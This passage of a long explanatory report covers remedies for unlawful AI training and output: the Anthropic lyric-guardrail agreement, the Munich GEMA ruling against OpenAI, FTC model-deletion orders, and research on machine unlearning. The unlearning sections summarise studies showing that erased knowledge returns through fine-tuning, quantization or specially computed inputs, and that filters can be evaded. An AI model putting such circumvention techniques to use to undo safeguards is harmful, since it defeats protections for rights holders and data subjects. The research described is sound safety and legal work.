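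Anthropic must keep these guardrails in its existing models and products. The agreement does not record how often the guardrails failed in January 2025, so this requirement does not set a firm baseline.

For new models and products, Anthropic must apply guardrails to text input and output "in a manner consistent with" the existing ones. It could do so and still let more lyrics through, because the same filter can perform worse on a new model that has memorised more lyrics or is better at following unusual instructions. The clause mentions only text, so it is unclear whether it would cover a product that sang the lyrics aloud.

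Anthropic may change the guardrails as long as the changes do not "materially diminish the efficacy" of the guardrails. The agreement defines neither "materially" nor "efficacy". Suppose the guardrails stop 99 of every 100 requests for lyrics, and a change reduces this to 98. Anthropic could correctly call that a drop of about 1 per cent, and the publishers could correctly reply that twice as many requests now succeed. The clause also applies only to changes that Anthropic makes, so Anthropic does not break it if an unchanged filter becomes less effective because users find a new way past it.

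The complaint procedure partly makes up for this. While the lawsuit lasts, the publishers can notify Anthropic in writing that the guardrails are not effectively preventing output that copies all or part of their lyrics or adapts them. Anthropic must investigate and send a detailed written answer that either explains when and how it will fix the problem or states clearly that it will not. The publishers can also ask the judge to step in quickly.

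As in the Napster case, Anthropic learns about specific failures from the people most likely to notice them. But its duty is weaker than Napster's. It must respond "expeditiously", with no fixed deadline, and it may decline to fix the problem. The judge can enforce the agreement "by all lawful and appropriate means", but if the parties dispute how well the safeguards work, she would first have to choose a way to measure that.

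### Guardrails as evidence

The parties have since argued about the guardrails mainly as evidence of who is liable. In October 2025, Judge Lee allowed the publishers to pursue claims that Anthropic was responsible for infringement by Claude's users. One of these claims required Anthropic to have known about specific infringements. According to Loeb & Loeb, the publishers argued that it did know, because the guardrails analysed requests and answers and alerted it to copied lyrics. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion* quotes the judge as writing that "based on these allegations" Anthropic had actual knowledge. At that stage she had to take the publishers' allegations as true, so this was not a finding about what Anthropic knew.

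According to Complete Music Update (2025), Anthropic had objected that general awareness that infringement was possible is not enough for liability, and that automated guardrails designed to prevent infringement do not prove knowledge of it. The dispute matters to anyone who orders filters, because if each alert can later count against the company, the company has a reason to keep fewer records, yet it needs those records to find out what the filter misses. This case may not settle the question, because the publishers asked in April 2026 to withdraw these claims permanently (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions*, 2026).

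The parties also disagreed about which outputs each side had to disclose. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music, Anthropic spar over meaning of court's discovery ruling* (2025) describes a dispute over the publishers' investigation of outputs that the guardrails had not stopped. The dispute involved a set of 15,000 prompts and outputs and a sample of 5 million. Anthropic wanted the same information from the publishers about both, and the publishers accused it of trying to expand the judge's order. According to Law360, Anthropic was still asking the court in December 2025 for the prompts and outputs that the publishers' investigators had used in testing.

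Each side's description of the failures leaves out important details of the tests. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers state that Claude produced exact or nearly exact lyrics to all 499 songs now in the case when asked directly, and also did so in response to dozens of indirect requests, some of which did not ask for lyrics at all. If so, a filter that checked only requests would have missed some of these outputs. But calculating a failure rate would also require the number of attempts. The publishers also maintain that Anthropic added its guardrails only after they sued, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Outputs from before the guardrails were added would not show how well they work.

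Anthropic gives a different account. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), the company says that it had long used guardrails and later strengthened them, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs. In an earlier filing, quoted in TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*, Anthropic called any past failure "a 'bug,' not a 'feature'". Who typed the request may affect who is liable, but it matters much less for judging the safeguard, since an investigator who asks plainly for a lyric is doing what a fan would do.

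At a hearing on 21 October 2026, Judge Lee did not rule but suggested that "mash-up" lyrics, which combine parts of different songs, might be fair use, which US law permits without a licence, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. If she ruled that way, a filter broad enough to catch mash-ups would block lawful text, and one that looked only for long exact passages would be closer to the law. At a later hearing, she complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute, as Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports. Nobody can calculate a filter's error rate until the court decides which outputs the filter should block.

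### The Munich judgment

The Munich court set OpenAI a narrower task. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, based its case on the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which according to Bird & Bird include "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach, "Männer" by Herbert Grönemeyer and "Über den Wolken" by Reinhard Mey. The court largely granted GEMA's claims against two OpenAI companies for an injunction, information and damages, according to PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025). It left the amount of damages to be decided later.

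The Munich court held OpenAI responsible for the answers, although users had typed the requests. Hitz (2026), in *The Show is Over (for the Time Being)*, summarises the rule as holding operators liable when simple requests produce complete lyrics. In California, by contrast, Anthropic argues that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer. The Munich approach gives operators a stronger reason to check their models' answers, because they cannot shift the blame to a user who merely asked for a song.

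The court issued the injunction and refused to give OpenAI a grace period for technical difficulty. If only the answers are considered, this was not especially harsh, because a filter that matches answers against nine known texts is about as easy to build as any filter in this field, and OpenAI could run it on its own servers without retraining the model.

Near-copies make filtering somewhat harder, because a filter for exact matches would miss altered lyrics. GEMA also complained that ChatGPT had attributed altered lyrics to the songwriters, but the court dismissed that claim, which concerned the songwriters' personality rights. German injunctions extend to equivalent infringements, so OpenAI could not safely assume that changing a few words would be enough to comply. JUVE Patent's *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* reports that the parties also argued at the hearing over whether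 newer versions of the chatbot still infringed.

TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* notes that the court found infringement in the model as well as in its outputs. On this view, OpenAI would still be infringing copyright even if its filters blocked every copied line, because the lyrics would remain in the model's weights. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. If that court upholds the finding about the model, OpenAI will need a licence or a model that no longer contains the lyrics.

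## What does deleting training data or a whole model achieve?

The surest way to remove song lyrics from a model's weights is to delete the weights. Since 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has required companies to delete models, mostly over the misuse of personal data. Some copyright owners now want the same remedy. Its effect depends on what the company has to delete.

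| What the company destroys | What this stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stored files | New training on those files, and leaks of them | Every model already trained on them |
| The model | That model's output | Models derived from it, and copies that others hold |
| Derived models and products | Their output too | Copies outside the company's control |

A derived model may be a fine-tuned version of the original or a new model trained on the original's answers, a process called distillation.

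### Why a model outlives its training data

The finished weights combine the effects of all the training examples, with no record of which example caused which change. A language model is "not a filing cabinet", as Jevan Hutson says in an interview with UW Law, the University of Washington's law school. If a school calculates its pupils' average height and then shreds the measurements, the average stays the same. The school could still take one pupil out of the average if it knew that pupil's height. A developer has no equally simple way to remove a training example from the weights, because the effect of each example depended on all the examples before it.

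A company can still leave a record out of every future training run. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls this prospective exclusion and warns that people confuse it with unlearning. Exclusion mostly requires good record-keeping, but unlearning requires changing an existing model, which is much harder.

Deleting files changes a system that looks them up while it runs. A face-recognition system typically uses a model to turn each face into a list of numbers, called a face embedding, and compares it with stored embeddings of known people. Once the company deletes somebody's photo and embedding, the system can no longer identify that person, even though the model's weights have not changed. A chatbot that searches a collection of documents before it answers cannot quote a document that the company has removed, unless the model has also memorised it. A judge considering deletion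 therefore needs to know whether the system looks things up in the data, has learned from it, or both.

### The FTC's orders

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data through an app, was the first company the FTC ordered to delete its algorithms. In November 2019, the FTC's *Final Order* gave it ten days to delete the data and any work product that originated even partly from it, including "any algorithms or equations". The company also had to name everyone it had shared the data or anything derived from it with. But it had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never responded to the complaint, according to the Benton Institute, so nobody argued about whether the FTC could demand this.

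Everalbum was still in business in 2021, running a photo storage app called Ever and also trading as Paravision. According to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*, the FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The company neither admitted nor denied this. Weil (2021) notes that earlier FTC orders had let companies keep their algorithms even when they had to delete the underlying data. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, called the new approach a "course correction".

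The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to close their accounts. The company had 90 days to delete the face embeddings of users who had not expressly agreed to them. It also had 90 days to delete all "Affected Work Product", which means "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from users of its Ever app, including ordinary photos of their faces.

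The rule for models is stricter than the rule for data. Everalbum could keep its current users' photos, but it had to delete a model trained on them. It could then train a new face-recognition model on those photos if it first explained the purpose and got each user's express consent. The order did not close the business, and the 90-day deadline may have given the company enough time to train a replacement on lawful data before deleting the old model. The FTC relied on the company's own sworn statements as proof of deletion, which is a weak check.

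In December 2023, the FTC settled with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition in hundreds of shops to look for suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. The FTC says the settlement required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms or other products developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. According to the HIPAA Journal, Rite Aid had 45 days to delete its own photos and videos, and 60 days to find everyone who had received them and tell them to delete their copies.

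This goes further than the Everalbum order, but Rite Aid only had to give the instruction. A recipient that ignored it would probably not have broken the order, though the FTC could have started a separate case. The settlement also banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, which probably protected customers more than the deletion did. The FTC blamed the false matches partly on blurry images, poor staff training and a failure to test the system. Rite Aid could have repeated all these mistakes with a new model.

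### Photos from 2014, deleted in 2026

The case of the dating site OkCupid shows how late deletion can come. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai, an AI company, and in September 2014 Clarifai's chief executive asked one of them for access to OkCupid users' photos. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, OkCupid's owner gave Clarifai nearly three million photos and demographic and location data. The site's privacy policy did not allow such sharing. Clarifai paid nothing and signed no contract, and OkCupid's owner put no limits on how it could use the data.

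The FTC's settlement with OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas on 30 March 2026 requires no payment or deletion, according to *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026). The FTC announced that the settlement bars the companies from misrepresenting how they handle personal data. On the same day, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people viewed deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule out either.

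Clarifai was not a defendant and nobody accused it of wrongdoing, but it certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data. Nine days later it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* adds that Clarifai did not respond when asked how many models there were or how long it had used them.

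Without those answers, nobody outside Clarifai can tell how much the company lost by the deletion. A face-recognition model from 2014 was probably worth very little by 2026, but Clarifai may have kept using the photos to train newer models. It may also have built newer models from the old ones, and it is unclear whether it would count those as "trained on the data".

An order for OkCupid to delete its own files would not have affected Clarifai's models, because OkCupid did not have them. A clause like the one in the Rite Aid settlement would at least have required OkCupid to ask Clarifai to delete them.

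The law firm Mintz (2024), writing about Rite Aid, expected the FTC to order model deletion more often. The agency's priorities have since changed. Inside Privacy reports that the FTC has set aside an order against Rytr, which sells AI writing tools, under a government plan for the agency to review orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". The Rytr order concerned a different problem, but the same review could extend to deletion orders. The FTC still orders data deletion, however. Alston & Bird report that a final order, proposed in December 2025, requires an education-technology provider to delete data within 90 days.

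### Anthropic's pirated books

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors got Anthropic to destroy files but not models. They had sued the company for downloading books from two pirate collections, LibGen and PiLiMi. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The two sides then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books.

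The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), filed on 20 July, confirms that the pirated copies covered by the settlement must be destroyed. One objector also wanted Anthropic to delete its models. The court overruled this and several other requests because they went beyond the settlement and its available remedies. It did not decide whether a judge could order a model deleted after a trial.

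The court also cited Anthropic's statement that no part of either collection was in the training data of its "commercially released large language models". If that is right, deleting those models would remove nothing learned from the pirated files. The statement does not cover models that Anthropic never released commercially, and the court attributed it to Anthropic rather than adopting it as a finding.

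The authors can still sue over Claude's output, and over anything Anthropic does from 25 August 2025 onwards. The first right could be valuable, since researchers extracted nearly all of a Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model could have learned the text from another copy, such as a scanned or online one, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement. But destroying the pirated files doesn't stop Claude from reproducing the book.

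### Are the weights a copy?

In copyright cases, a court's power to have a model destroyed may depend on whether the weights count as a copy of the work. Two European courts disagreed on this within days of each other in November 2025. A Munich court treated the lyrics in the weights of OpenAI's models as a reproduction, even if the weights held them only as probabilities. The High Court in London rejected Getty Images' claim against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*, it held that the model was not an "infringing copy" because its weights did not contain or reproduce the photographs.

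The two courts disagree more about the law than about the facts. Models memorise some works and not others, so one model can contain a famous song while another contains no usable trace of a particular photograph. The legal disagreement affects deletion because German copyright law lets an owner demand the destruction of unlawful copies unless that would be disproportionate, whereas an English court that followed the Getty ruling would have no infringing copy to destroy.

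American courts may not need to decide whether a model's weights are a copy of its training data. Under the US Copyright Act, a judge can order the destruction of unlawful copies and of "articles by means of which" somebody could reproduce them. Congress had printing plates and film negatives in mind, but a model that can be made to output a whole novel arguably fits the description. The FTC does not need to show that the weights are a copy, because it argues that a company should not profit from data it obtained unlawfully.

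Some researchers think that how a company built a model should matter more than what the model contains. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that unauthorised copying for training can be a complete legal wrong in itself, which filters or unlearning cannot later cure. By the same reasoning, deleting the model would not cure it either, and would only stop the company from continuing to use what it had gained.

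### Is deletion out of proportion?

*The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) argues that deletion can be far too severe. The FTC's orders cover any model trained even partly on unlawful data, which Wilf-Townsend calls a "no bad bytes" rule, according to Margot Kaminski's review in Jotwell. Under such a rule, a single unlawful photo could require deleting a model trained on a billion lawful ones.

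Deleting a whole model can be most disproportionate when it is a large language model. A 100,000-word novel is one hundred-millionth of a training set of ten trillion words. If a court ordered the model destroyed over that novel, everyone who used it for something else would lose it too. *Ordering Model Deletion* (Wilf-Townsend, 2024) cites the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI as a case where deletion would probably be disproportionate.

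Wilf-Townsend proposes that courts ask how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. Even if little of it did, deletion could be justified, depending on how blameworthy the company was, how much each side would suffer and whether a milder remedy would work. This test would weigh against destroying GPT-4o in the Munich case, because nine songs contributed almost nothing to the model's value and a filter could block most copies of them. Applying the test to Clarifai would require the information that the company did not give Reuters.

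Supporters of deletion answer that a milder remedy may make breaking the law worthwhile. Suppose a company could license a set of photos for $1 million, or take them and run a one-in-four risk of getting caught. If the penalty is only the licence fee, taking the photos costs $250,000 on average. If the company would also lose a model worth $20 million, the average cost rises to more than $5 million. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, another former FTC commissioner, said that companies that collect data illegally should not profit from the data or from "any algorithm developed using it".

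This is a good argument against a company that knew what it was doing. It is weaker against one whose supplier included a few unlicensed photos in a large collection, because the company would lose just as much for a mistake it could hardly have prevented. Wilf-Townsend addresses that difference by asking about blame.

Deletion also saves a court from putting a price on lost privacy. Kaminski objects that Wilf-Townsend's test would bring that problem back, since someone would have to value the data's contribution to the model. The most direct way to measure that contribution is to retrain the model without the data and compare the two versions, but retraining costs about as much as the original training.

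Even that comparison can mislead. A model trained on half a million novels would be hardly any worse without one of them, so each author's contribution would come out close to zero, even though the model would probably write much worse fiction without any of them. Under a test based on value, an author who sued alone would almost never get the model deleted, but half a million authors suing together might.

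### Recalling a harmful model

Christina Lee, a law professor at George Washington University, argues in a forthcoming article that the FTC has been using one name for two remedies, disgorgement and recall. Kaminski's review explains the difference. Disgorgement takes away what a company gained by breaking the law, so it depends on where the training data came from. A recall takes a dangerous product off the market because of the harm it does to people, so it can apply even if the company did nothing wrong in building the model.

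Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum fit the idea of disgorgement. Rite Aid is closer to a recall, because the FTC objected to the system's harm to shoppers as well as to the handling of data. A court that confuses the two can easily choose the wrong test, because knowing whether a model's training photos were stolen or properly licensed doesn't show whether the model will accuse innocent people of theft.

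Recalls also vary in severity. For an ordinary product, a regulator might begin with a warning label or a repair, and only later stop sales or require refunds. The equivalent for a model might be a new filter or a temporary withdrawal. The EU's AI Act already allows authorities to order the recall or withdrawal of AI systems. For models that produce harmful output, starting with milder measures avoids much of Wilf-Townsend's objection, because destruction is the last step. It does less for people who complain that a company used their data without permission, since the company still benefits from that data after a repair makes the model safer.

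Lee also points out that deletion can harm the wrong companies. One company may collect the data, another may train a general model on it, and hundreds more may build products on that model. If a regulator has the general model destroyed, the company that collected the data may lose nothing, while the companies that built on the model lose their products. In a milder example, the FTC accused OkCupid of misleading its users, but Clarifai was the company that ended up deleting models.

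### What deletion leaves behind

Destroying a model on one company's servers has no effect on copies elsewhere. If the developer has released the weights for download, it has no practical way to get them back and may not know who has them. Cambridge Analytica had to name the people who had received its data, so the FTC at least knew where to look for other copies. That requirement works when a developer has shared a model with a few business partners, but not when anyone could download it.

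Distillation is harder for an order to cover. A company could run an old face-recognition model on a new set of licensed photos, then train a second model to produce the same results. The second model would learn much of what the first knew without using the original photos. The Everalbum order covers models developed "using" its users' biometric information and does not mention models trained on another model's output. The FTC could argue that the second model used the information indirectly, but a company could plausibly dispute that. The Cambridge Analytica order covers anything that "originated, in whole or in part" from the data, which fits a distilled model better.

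If the broader wording covered every trace of a deleted model's output, it would eventually reach companies that had never heard of the original data, because AI-generated text is all over the internet and many developers train on it. A drafter could limit the rule to models that the same company, or somebody working with it, had deliberately trained on the deleted model's output. That would cover the obvious way to keep a model's abilities after deleting it, without making every developer search the internet for that model's output.

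Deletion also leaves the company with the money the model has already earned. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not use section 13(b) of the FTC Act, one of its main legal powers, to recover past profits. Wilf-Townsend argues that model deletion is still allowed after this ruling because it is not a payment and affects only the company's future conduct. Kaminski suspects that the commissioners who promoted deletion were partly looking for a replacement for the money they could no longer recover. Deletion is only a partial replacement, because a company that deletes a model after five years of use keeps the revenue from those years. It loses only what the model would have earned afterwards, which may be very little if a newer model has already replaced it.

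## Can a trained model be made to forget?

If a company deletes a whole model over one person's records, it also loses what the model learned from everyone else. Unlearning is meant to avoid that loss by changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never used certain data. Retraining without the data does this reliably but is very expensive for a large model. Researchers have published many cheaper methods, but these mostly make the material harder to retrieve without removing it.

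### What European law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can demand that a company erase their personal data, for example if they withdraw consent or the company processed the data unlawfully. Lawyers still disagree about how this right to erasure applies to a model's weights, because they contain no separate record to delete.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed the question in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish regulator had requested. The EDPB says personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, so regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that somebody could extract a person's data from it, or obtain that data through questions,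 whether deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology.

Companies have a strong reason to meet this standard. If a company can show that running its model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if the training was unlawful. An unlearning method that worked could therefore let a company keep using a model it had trained unlawfully.

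When a regulator finds a breach, it can fine the company, restrict its use of the data or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, it can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. The opinion mentions retraining only as a step the company might take to remedy the breach, which regulators may consider when deciding whether deletion is proportionate. Like the Chinese rules in the Ultraman case, the opinion sets no standard for how completely the retrained model must have forgotten the data.

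### Exact unlearning

Two training runs on the same data usually produce different weights, because each run starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order. It would therefore make no sense to require an unlearned model to match a retrained one number for number. Exact unlearning requires the two to have the same probability distribution, so that any given result is as likely to come from unlearning as from training without the data. Let *D* be the training data, *F* the part to forget, *A* the training procedure and *U* the unlearning procedure. Then, for every set *S* of possible models:

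P(*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*) ∈ *S*) = P(*A*(*D* without *F*) ∈ *S*)

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) applies a similar idea to single facts. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model that had truly forgotten the year would have the same weights, apart from random differences between training runs, so nobody could recover the year from the weights by any method.

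Retraining from scratch meets this definition. In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published a method that also meets it but needs less computation. The developer divides the training data into, say, 20 equal parts, called shards, and trains a separate model on each. All 20 models respond to every request, and a program combines their answers, for instance by a vote. To forget one record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, using 5 per cent of the data, because the other 19 models never used the record.

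This saving shrinks quickly as the number of records grows. If 100 records are scattered at random across 20 shards, the probability that they all miss a particular shard is (19/20)<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent.

| Records to forget | Chance that a given shard contains none of them | Average share of the data to retrain on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | 60% | 40% |
| 50 | 8% | 92% |
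| 100 | 0.6% | 99% |

Using more shards reduces the amount of retraining, but it makes each model weaker. With 1,000 shards, forgetting 100 records would mean retraining on only about 10 per cent of the data, but each model would have learned from a thousandth of the full dataset, and language models need a great deal of text to write well. The developer could also save money by collecting requests and retraining once for all of them, but the GDPR normally gives a company only a month to respond to each request.

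*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer must plan for this kind of unlearning before training starts. It is no use for models already trained in the ordinary way, including those that courts have dealt with so far.

The developer also has to find every record. The words of a hit song appear on lyric sites, fan pages and forums, so copies of a single song from the Munich case could easily end up in all 20 shards. With photographs, it is harder to decide which records a request covers. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to remove someone's pictures should include family photos, or photos in which that person is only in the background. Exact unlearning guarantees that the model forgets the records the developer lists, but the developer still has to choose them.

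### Changing the weights without retraining

Approximate methods start from the finished model and adjust its weights. Many of them use the loss, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the correct next token. Ordinary training lowers the loss, while gradient ascent raises it on the text to be forgotten, so the model becomes less likely to produce that text.

Gradient ascent on its own can ruin a model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tried it on a model that had learned the Harry Potter novels. The model stopped reproducing the novels, but its score on related material that it was supposed to keep also fell to zero. Developers therefore add a second aim, which is to keep the loss low on a sample of other text. The procedure then minimises:

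λ × (loss on text to retain) − (loss on text to forget)

The number λ sets how much the developer prioritizes preserving the rest of the model. The two aims conflict because a model uses many of the same weights for a novel and for ordinary English. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to reduce the conflict, such as raising the loss more gently or freezing the weights that matter most for everything else.

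Other methods change the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. One, RMU, trains the model to scramble those numbers when the text concerns an unwanted subject and to leave them almost unchanged otherwise. Later layers then receive little they can use to answer questions about that subject. Ren and colleagues classify this as suppression, because it controls what the model does without trying to remove every trace of the data. They also report growing evidence that gradient ascent, though intended to remove those traces, mostly suppresses them.

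Developers often want to remove a subject or style from an image generator, a process researchers call concept erasure. To erase Van Gogh's style, a developer can fine-tune the model until the words "Van Gogh" no longer steer it towards that style, or even steer it away. The developer then doesn't have to find every Van Gogh in the training data. But the fine-tuning usually concentrates on the name, and as the tests with Mario showed, users can get the same picture without using the name.

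### How forgotten material comes back

Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning had removed facts or only hidden them. They made a small language model, Llama 3 8B, unlearn a set of facts. Then they fine-tuned it on four-fifths of those facts and asked it about the rest. They chose facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, so a model that had lost the remaining answers could not have learned them from this fine-tuning.

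Each run used 628 questions for fine-tuning and 157 for testing. The researchers tried three unlearning methods: gradient ascent with a retained sample, RMU, and training on wrong answers. On facts from its original training, the model recovered at least 88 per cent of the accuracy of a model given the same fine-tuning but no unlearning. That figure slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because a model can guess on multiple-choice questions. But guessing alone would recover far less than 88 per cent. If the comparison model scored 80 per cent, for example, guessing among four options would recover 31 per cent of its accuracy.

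The results were different when the researchers taught the model invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn them. With two of the three methods, less than 35 per cent of the accuracy came back, which is not far above guessing. If a company shows a court its unlearning method on a made-up song that it has just taught the model, the method may look much better than it would on a real song from the original training data.

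Forgotten material can also return without anyone trying to recover it. Companies often compress a model through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Zhang and colleagues compressed models that had been made to forget news articles or the Harry Potter novels. When the forgetting method was also designed to preserve the model's other abilities, the models retained an average of 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge before compression and 83 per cent after compression to four bits per weight.

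Compression can undo unlearning because it rounds the model's weights. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. Four-bit compression rounds every weight in the group to a multiple of 25. If unlearning changed a weight from 3 to 5, both values would round to 0 and the change would disappear. Eight-bit compression rounds to multiples of about 1.6, so the two values would remain different. In the experiments, it had little effect on unlearning. Unlearning methods keep their changes small to avoid damaging the model, which makes the changes easy to lose in rounding.

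Zhang and colleagues then tried making larger changes to selected parts of the model. With one method, this reduced the compressed model's overlap with the text of the novels from 75.6 to 16.4 on a 100-point scale, close to the 14.3 of a model retrained without the novels. But the model's score on related material that it should have kept fell from 51.3 to 35.5, and a statistical test could still detect that it had learned from the novels.

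Image generators can also reproduce concepts that were supposedly erased from them. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Pham, Marshall and colleagues recovered such concepts without changing the models' weights, by using specially computed inputs that did not correspond to any ordinary word. Erasure had broken the link between a concept's name and its image, but the model could still produce the image.

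These experiments are now two or three years old, but newer methods have not solved the problem. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) used invented personal data to test 20 published methods that change a model's weights. None demonstrably removed the data. Some left the data easy to retrieve with a direct question, and others damaged the model so badly that it stopped working properly. One method that trained the model to refuse withstood the tests, but the researchers could not confirm that the data was gone. The only method that achieved selective forgetting garbles the input before the model reads it and leaves the weights unchanged.

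The models in that study were small, with seven to nine billion weights, so the exact results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems. The best method also differed between models, so a company cannot rely on a good result from a different model. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed research up to mid-2026 in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* and likewise found no family of methods that matched retraining without the data.

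Yu and colleagues also looked at AI agents, which can search documents and use other software before they answer. Someone's data may be in an agent's instructions or document collection as well as in its weights. In one test, a filter removed a date of birth from the agent's answer, but the date was still in the agent's search results. When the data was in the instructions or the document collection, agents revealed it in 22 to 86 per cent of queries. Two standard unlearning tests would have detected none of these leaks, because they check only what the model learned in training. An order to make a model forget someone should therefore also cover the documents the model can look up.

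### Keeping the data out from the start

A developer who is about to train a new model anyway can leave the material out. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology texts that might help someone develop a weapon. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. A program flagged every document that contained at least two words from a list of technical terms. In the strictest version, the researchers dropped all flagged documents, which removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training phase. In another version, they used a classifier to review the flagged documents from the last phase of training and kept many of them.

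The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did about as well as before on subjects other than biology. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text, but the models remained substantially resistant. Safeguards that developers add after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps, so filtering withstood at least ten times as much fine-tuning.

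The strictest filter was a keyword list, the same crude tool that failed to block Ultraman. Filtering training documents is easier because their writers were not trying to evade the filter, whereas a user who meets a refusal can try another word. Wrongly flagging a document also does less harm than refusing a user's lawful request, because the model only loses a little knowledge. However, this filter removed a whole subject. To remove one person or one song, the developer would still have to find every mention or copy, and the filter's success with biology does not show how well that would work.

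Filtering also doesn't stop models from using information that users supply, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal representations helped, but no combination they tried withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage used together. They also tried to strengthen the filter by training models on false biology texts, but this brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous topics, perhaps because the texts taught them enough about the subject to make better guesses.

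Filtering helps only with models that a company has yet to train, which is its main drawback for a court. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) explores a method that starts from an existing model. The developer first applies an approximate unlearning method, so the model stops producing the unwanted material, and then distils it into a new model that starts with random weights. Because the new model learns only from what the old one produces, it should not pick up knowledge still hidden in the old weights. One experiment aimed to make models that had learned English and Korean forget Korean. The new models were harder to retrain on the forgotten material than the old ones.

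O'Brien and colleagues describe this work as a proof of concept, since it used models of up to 500 million weights and only 500 steps of fine-tuning to try to bring the material back. The method also took a lot of computation, because the new model needed as many training steps as the original. A deletion order as broad as the one against Cambridge Analytica might still cover the new model, however little of the material it retained.

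### What a model can produce without the data

Even perfect removal of the data does not guarantee that the model will stop producing similar content. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but did contain people's own photos from places such as Disney World. Asked for Mickey Mouse, the model drew something that a court might well find too similar to the original.

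The developers could remove those photos as well, but they would have to stop somewhere. Bogen and colleagues suggest that developers might have to remove comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human figure to ensure that a model could never draw Spider-Man. The model would then be useless for many lawful pictures. The same problem arises with toxic molecules, because somebody can work out the formula of one from school chemistry.

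A model can also reveal personal data that was not in its training data. One that has learned how phone numbers look may produce a real number it never saw. It may also infer sensitive information. Suppose a company retrains its model without a man's medical records, as he asked. If a user then gives the model his age, address and other details, it may still infer his illness from what it learned about similar people.

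Bogen and colleagues conclude that removing data from a model and suppressing its output are separate aims, and that achieving one does not achieve the other. A judge who orders a company to make its model "forget" somebody should therefore decide which of the two that person needs. If the person objects to the company using her records without permission, the company has to stop using them, and filtering the model's answers does not help. A filter might be more useful if she objects to what the chatbot tells strangers about her, since removing her records may change very little.

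### When suppression may be enough

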